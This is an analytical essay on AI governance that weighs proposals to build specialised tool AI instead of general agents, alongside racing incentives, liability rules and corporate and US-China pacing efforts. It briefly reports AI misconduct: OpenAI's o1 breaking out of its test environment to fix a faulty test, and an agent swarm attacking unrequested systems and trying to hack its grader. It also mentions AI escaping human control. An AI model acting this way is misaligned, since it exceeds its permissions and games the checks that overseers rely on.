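Official concern about frontier AI has grown even as AI Plus has expanded. In November 2026, a few days before the American and Chinese presidents discussed guardrails for AI, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published Qing Yuan's essay on the global governance of AI, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026). Qing Yuan warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion", the essay adds, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and could even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (Qiushi, 2026).

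According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) had reported in September that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the risks that American researchers describe.

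Qing Yuan wants red lines that nobody may cross and AI that always stays under human control, but does not call for a slowdown. The essay also supports reasonable room for companies to experiment and the full use of AI to strengthen the economy. Qing Yuan recommends starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. Countries could agree on these fairly easily, and working together on them would build some trust, but it would not require any laboratory to train a smaller model.

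## Proposals to build specialised tools instead of general AI

Some researchers have proposed that developers build AI for limited tasks and postpone or give up general systems that act on their own. They argue that this would give people most of the benefits of AI while avoiding the worst of the danger.

### Many services instead of one mind

The engineer K. Eric Drexler objected to the usual picture of advanced AI as a single mind with its own goals. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) started from the services companies sell, such as translation and image recognition. He expected advanced AI to be a growing collection of such services, including the service of developing new ones. A customer would describe a job, and development services would suggest designs and ask questions, then build, test and upgrade a system. The finished system would do the job but would not rewrite itself.

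Drexler's main example is translation. The best possible translator would need a deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but each job would still be to turn one text into another. He thought a developer who optimised it for quality and efficiency would get a system that used all its knowledge for translating and none for making its own plans.

Drexler also expected AI to automate AI research one task at a time, so progress could accelerate without any single program improving itself. He called the incentives to build risky, self-transforming agents "remarkably small", because the services would already provide everything such an agent could.

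Drexler was right about research. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Drexler's forecast about incentives has held up less well, since the leading companies now sell general models that work as agents.

Drexler's proposal concerns the form that very capable AI should take, and he did not propose slowing its development. The AI services he described would eventually match or exceed human ability at almost everything, and he warned that they could make dangerous agents easier to build.

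### Closing the gates

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) calls on governments to stop the development of AGI but allow *Tool AI*. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on the risks of AI. He defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, at or above the level of the most capable people. Tool AI does not combine all three. For example, AlphaFold 2 is extremely good at one task and takes no actions. A self-driving car acts by itself but only drives. A chatbot that only answers questions, on any subject, is general and intelligent but has little autonomy.

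Aguirre proposes four measures to keep developers from combining all three. Governments would track the computing power that companies use to train and run AI, and would set hard limits on both. Developers of the most dangerous systems would face *strict liability*, meaning they would pay for any harm even if they had been careful, while makers of more limited systems would have some protection from it. Safety rules would become stricter as systems became more capable. He would consider more independent systems later, once scientists knew how to build them safely and people had deliberately chosen to build them.

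In October 2025 Aguirre's institute published a similar Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories welcomed AI tools that could improve health and prosperity, and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. The more limited *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research, but did not propose building specialised tools instead.

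### The argument in five premises

Someone who hopes that starting from needs will restrain the race has to accept five premises.

1. Specialised tools can meet most needs.
2. Funders, buyers or lawmakers can move money towards those tools.
3. Rivals will not build the general models that others give up.
4. Sales of useful tools will not pay for general models.
5. People can finish meeting a need, so a programme built on one can end, whereas there is always a more capable model to build.

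### Narrow jobs and narrow training

The evidence on whether specialised tools are good enough is mixed. AlphaFold 2 and the Indian monsoon forecasts succeeded with specialised designs, but general models have matched or overtaken specialised ones in mathematics and on medical exams.

A further problem is that a tool with a narrow job, such as Drexler's translator, may need very broad training. Training a model on enough text to translate perfectly would be most of the work of building a general model, and a customer could probably get it to write software as well. AlphaFold 2 is specialised in both its job and its training, so building it takes nobody much closer to general AI. Selling a general model only as a translator narrows its job but not its training, so it does not restrain anyone from building general AI.

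Aguirre's definition allows a general, highly intelligent model as long as it has little autonomy. But autonomy is probably the easiest of the three properties to add afterwards. A developer can write a program that feeds a model's answers back to it and lets it operate a computer until the task is done.

Developers may not fully control how autonomous a model is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that models behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. They cite OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. One such case doesn't show that every capable model will behave this way, but it suggests that labelling a product a tool is not enough to keep it from acting autonomously.

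### Why customers might prefer agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the essayist Gwern, makes the best-known objection to relying on tools. It responds to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, who then ran a charity evaluator. Karnofsky thought very capable AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. He thought this would make the AI much safer.

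Gwern replies that people would rather arrive without having to drive than be given directions, just as an investor would rather have profits than excellent advice about shares. People who check an AI's work also slow it down. If a human supervisor takes up half the time needed for each trading decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed.

People may also stop adding anything useful. In chess tournaments that allowed computer help, strong players at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch mistakes. By about 2007 the programs were so good that human errors, sometimes just a slip of the mouse, increasingly decided the games.

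Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiments to run will learn more efficiently. And an agent can do anything a tool can, by not acting, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

This last argument is right about ability but leaves out risk. A hospital may reasonably prefer software that cannot change a prescription to software that can but usually does not.

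The strength of the argument about speed depends heavily on the job. If an agent writes a program in ten minutes and an engineer takes thirty minutes to check it, dropping the check makes the work four times as fast. But if an AI suggests a new drug and a chemist spends two weeks checking it before ten years of trials, dropping the check saves less than half a percent of the time. A farmer who sows once a season gains nothing from software that makes the decision sooner. Tools will therefore compete best in medicine, farming and other fields where physical processes are slow, and worst in software and finance, where much of the money in AI is.

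Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters could delay the switch to agents, but thinks the commercial pressure will always be there.

### Moving the money

Public money can produce specialised tools, much as guaranteed markets helped bring forward vaccines and solar panels. But even the American orders for Covid-19 vaccines came to less than a twentieth of what four American technology companies have said they will spend on AI in 2026, so a government could pay for many excellent tools without drawing much money away from general models.

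Laws can do more, because they change the profit on a product that companies already want to sell. Suppose an AI agent would earn its maker $100 million a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $5 billion of damage. A version that asks a person before acting would earn $70 million a year and have a 0.1 percent chance of causing the same damage. A company that doesn't have to pay for the damage will sell the agent. Under strict liability, expected damages are $50 million a year for the agent and $5 million for the cautious version, so the expected profit is $50 million for the agent and $65 million for the cautious version.

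Aguirre's liability rule would work well for ordinary accidents but badly for the disasters he fears most, since a company cannot pay for damage that costs more than everything it owns.

### Who pays for general models

Customers who buy AI for particular jobs are already paying for general research. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Fortune's report on the company's securities filing. Its operating loss was $567 million, so sales covered about 97 percent of its operating costs, which include research.

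The filing also disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic has told investors its products could eventually compete for a market of $30 trillion. A company with spending commitments and promises to investors like these would find it very hard to limit itself to a modest range of specialised tools.

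A government that buys specialised tools only from firms that don't train general models may still fund general AI. If a start-up sells a hospital a $1 million system and pays a laboratory $300,000 for the general model inside it, the hospital has helped to pay for the laboratory's next model. Buying a specialised tool avoids this only if the tool contains no general model, as with AlphaFold 2, or uses one that is already free to download.

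### Whether rivals would step in

*Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Its signatories, who include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, are well placed to know. Amodei also argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has shown no wish to hold back either.

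If the leading laboratory stopped, its rivals might not fill the whole gap, because they learn a lot from the leader. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The others would have to discover for themselves some of what they now copy, and they would probably move more slowly for a while. This gives a leader somewhat more reason to slow down alone, but the others would still have strong reasons to continue.

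### When a need counts as met

Some needs have an end point, as when a vaccine contract expires or a hospital reaches its target of finding 60 percent of cancers. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) propose an economy based on this idea, which would replace optimising, which always seeks more, with *satisficing*, which seeks enough. They think AI is much more dangerous in an economy whose goal is endless growth than in one that aims to give everyone enough within environmental limits. They also prefer AI tools that support people's independence over AI agents.

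But the hospital's doctors will probably ask for 70 percent next, with good reason. Many needs have no obvious end, and "cure all diseases" is almost as open-ended as "build a more capable model". A funder who wants a programme to stop has to say in advance what counts as enough. Even then, when the programme stops, its engineers and chips could move to general AI.

O'Neill and colleagues see a similar problem with efficiency. They want to cap total resource use because a factory that uses less energy per product usually makes more products. A cap would restrain AI development whether or not anyone's needs had been met.

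### Security as a need

A government can also name a need that only winning the AI race would meet. On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that "whoever wins Superintelligence wins", and that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep it that way (Innocent, 2026, *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world*). He also rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, which he falsely called a hoax (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*).

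Trump spoke of winning rather than security. But Aguirre thinks governments that talk publicly about economic and scientific leadership see AGI, in private, as a military revolution comparable to nuclear weapons. An official who shares that view can easily describe building AGI first as a national need.

A need to have the most capable AI cannot restrain a race because it is relative. If the United States and China both have this need, at least one of them will always fall short and have a reason to spend more. A security need can be stated in ways that avoid this problem. If both countries need their banks to be safe from code-breaking, for example, both can meet that need by switching to newer cryptography, without building a better model.

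### Two developers and a prize

An example shows how much a payment for specialised tools would have to achieve. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between building such tools and racing to build a general model.

If both developers build tools, each makes a profit of $20 billion. Racing costs $30 billion, and the first to succeed earns $100 billion. A developer who races alone therefore makes $70 billion, while the other loses most of its customers and makes $5 billion. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each earns $50 billion on average, or $20 billion after costs. Accidents caused by hurrying cost each an expected $10 billion more, which leaves $10 billion.

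| Profit in billions of dollars | B builds tools | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A builds tools | A 20, B 20 | A 5, B 70 |
| A races | A 70, B 5 | A 10, B 10 |

If B builds tools, A makes $70 billion by racing and $20 billion by building tools. If B races, A makes $10 billion by racing and $5 billion by building tools. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both race and make $10 billion each, although they would have made $20 billion each if both had built tools.

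If a government pays for specialised tools but a developer can take the money and still race to build general AI, the payment adds the same amount to both choices and doesn't change which one the developer prefers. To influence that choice, the government has to restrict the payment to developers who don't race.

With a conditional payment of $30 billion, one developer takes the money and builds tools, while the other builds the general model without competition. If A is racing, B prefers tools, because 35 is more than 10. But if B builds tools, A still prefers racing, because 70 is more than 50. This outcome may be safer, since the remaining developer has less reason to hurry, but the general model still gets built.

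To get both developers to build tools, the government must pay each of them more than $50 billion, the difference between what a developer gains by racing alone and by building tools together. The required payment rises with the prize for being first, which may be very large. Aguirre says companies hope to capture a significant fraction of the world's $100 trillion annual output. If the prize were just 1 percent of one year's output, or $1 trillion, the payment to each developer would have to exceed $950 billion.

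An enforceable limit on general models can make building tools the better choice without the government having to match the prize for racing, because it makes winning that prize unlikely. Suppose inspectors can close a secret project before it finishes, so that the developer loses the $30 billion it has spent. If they catch half of such projects, a developer that races alone earns $20 billion on average (half of $70 billion minus half of $30 billion), the same as it would earn by building tools. If they catch more than half, building tools pays better, whether or not the other developer cheats.

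The numbers are invented, and real developers would choose repeatedly and face more than one rival. But the example shows why the inspectors matter. Congress could appoint them for two American companies, whereas the United States and China would need a treaty and a way to check that both complied. Aguirre thinks this is possible because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, though it will get harder as developers learn to train capable models with less computing power.

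Persuasion could also change the developers' choices. Aguirre argues that AGI would absorb power rather than give it to whoever built it. If both developers believed that winning would cost them an extra $60 billion, they would expect only $10 billion from racing alone, and both would choose tools. Belief in the danger has not been enough so far. Aguirre points out that the leaders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed a statement that advanced AI could cause human extinction, yet all three companies kept developing it. He thinks each participant expects to be the best steward of the technology, which would explain why they continued.

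### Where restraint stands

The companies have moved further than governments. In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. One was AI's growing role in building its successors. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them.

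He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic committed to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Pacing would not mean halting training, he wrote, and even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to make their models safer.

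Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on 12 September the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf also observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. An equal slowdown would tend to preserve the leader's advantage. Amodei says coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage or America's lead, which helps to explain the quick agreement.

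The US government has preferred voluntary promises. On the day of Trump's speech, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for an international framework for managing AI risks (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). A week later, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord contains no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026).

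In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors, and pace the frontier as a whole. He still called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI wants to pace development.

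Talks between the United States and China have produced less. After a state visit in September 2026, the White House announced further dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account was that AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included this. An incident channel may prevent a misunderstanding, but neither country has agreed to a limit on general models that the other could check.

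The companies want to match the pace of AI progress to the pace of safety work, whatever people use the models for, so none of these plans is based on society's needs. Amodei writes about needs, including his father's death from a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, but he uses them to explain why AI development should continue.

Aguirre comes closest to combining societal needs with restraint, since he wants tools for medicine, science and education as well as a ban. Even in his plan, the restraint would come from caps on computing power and liability rules. The promise of good tools means that people would give up less under the ban and find it easier to vote for, which may be the most useful way a list of needs can help.
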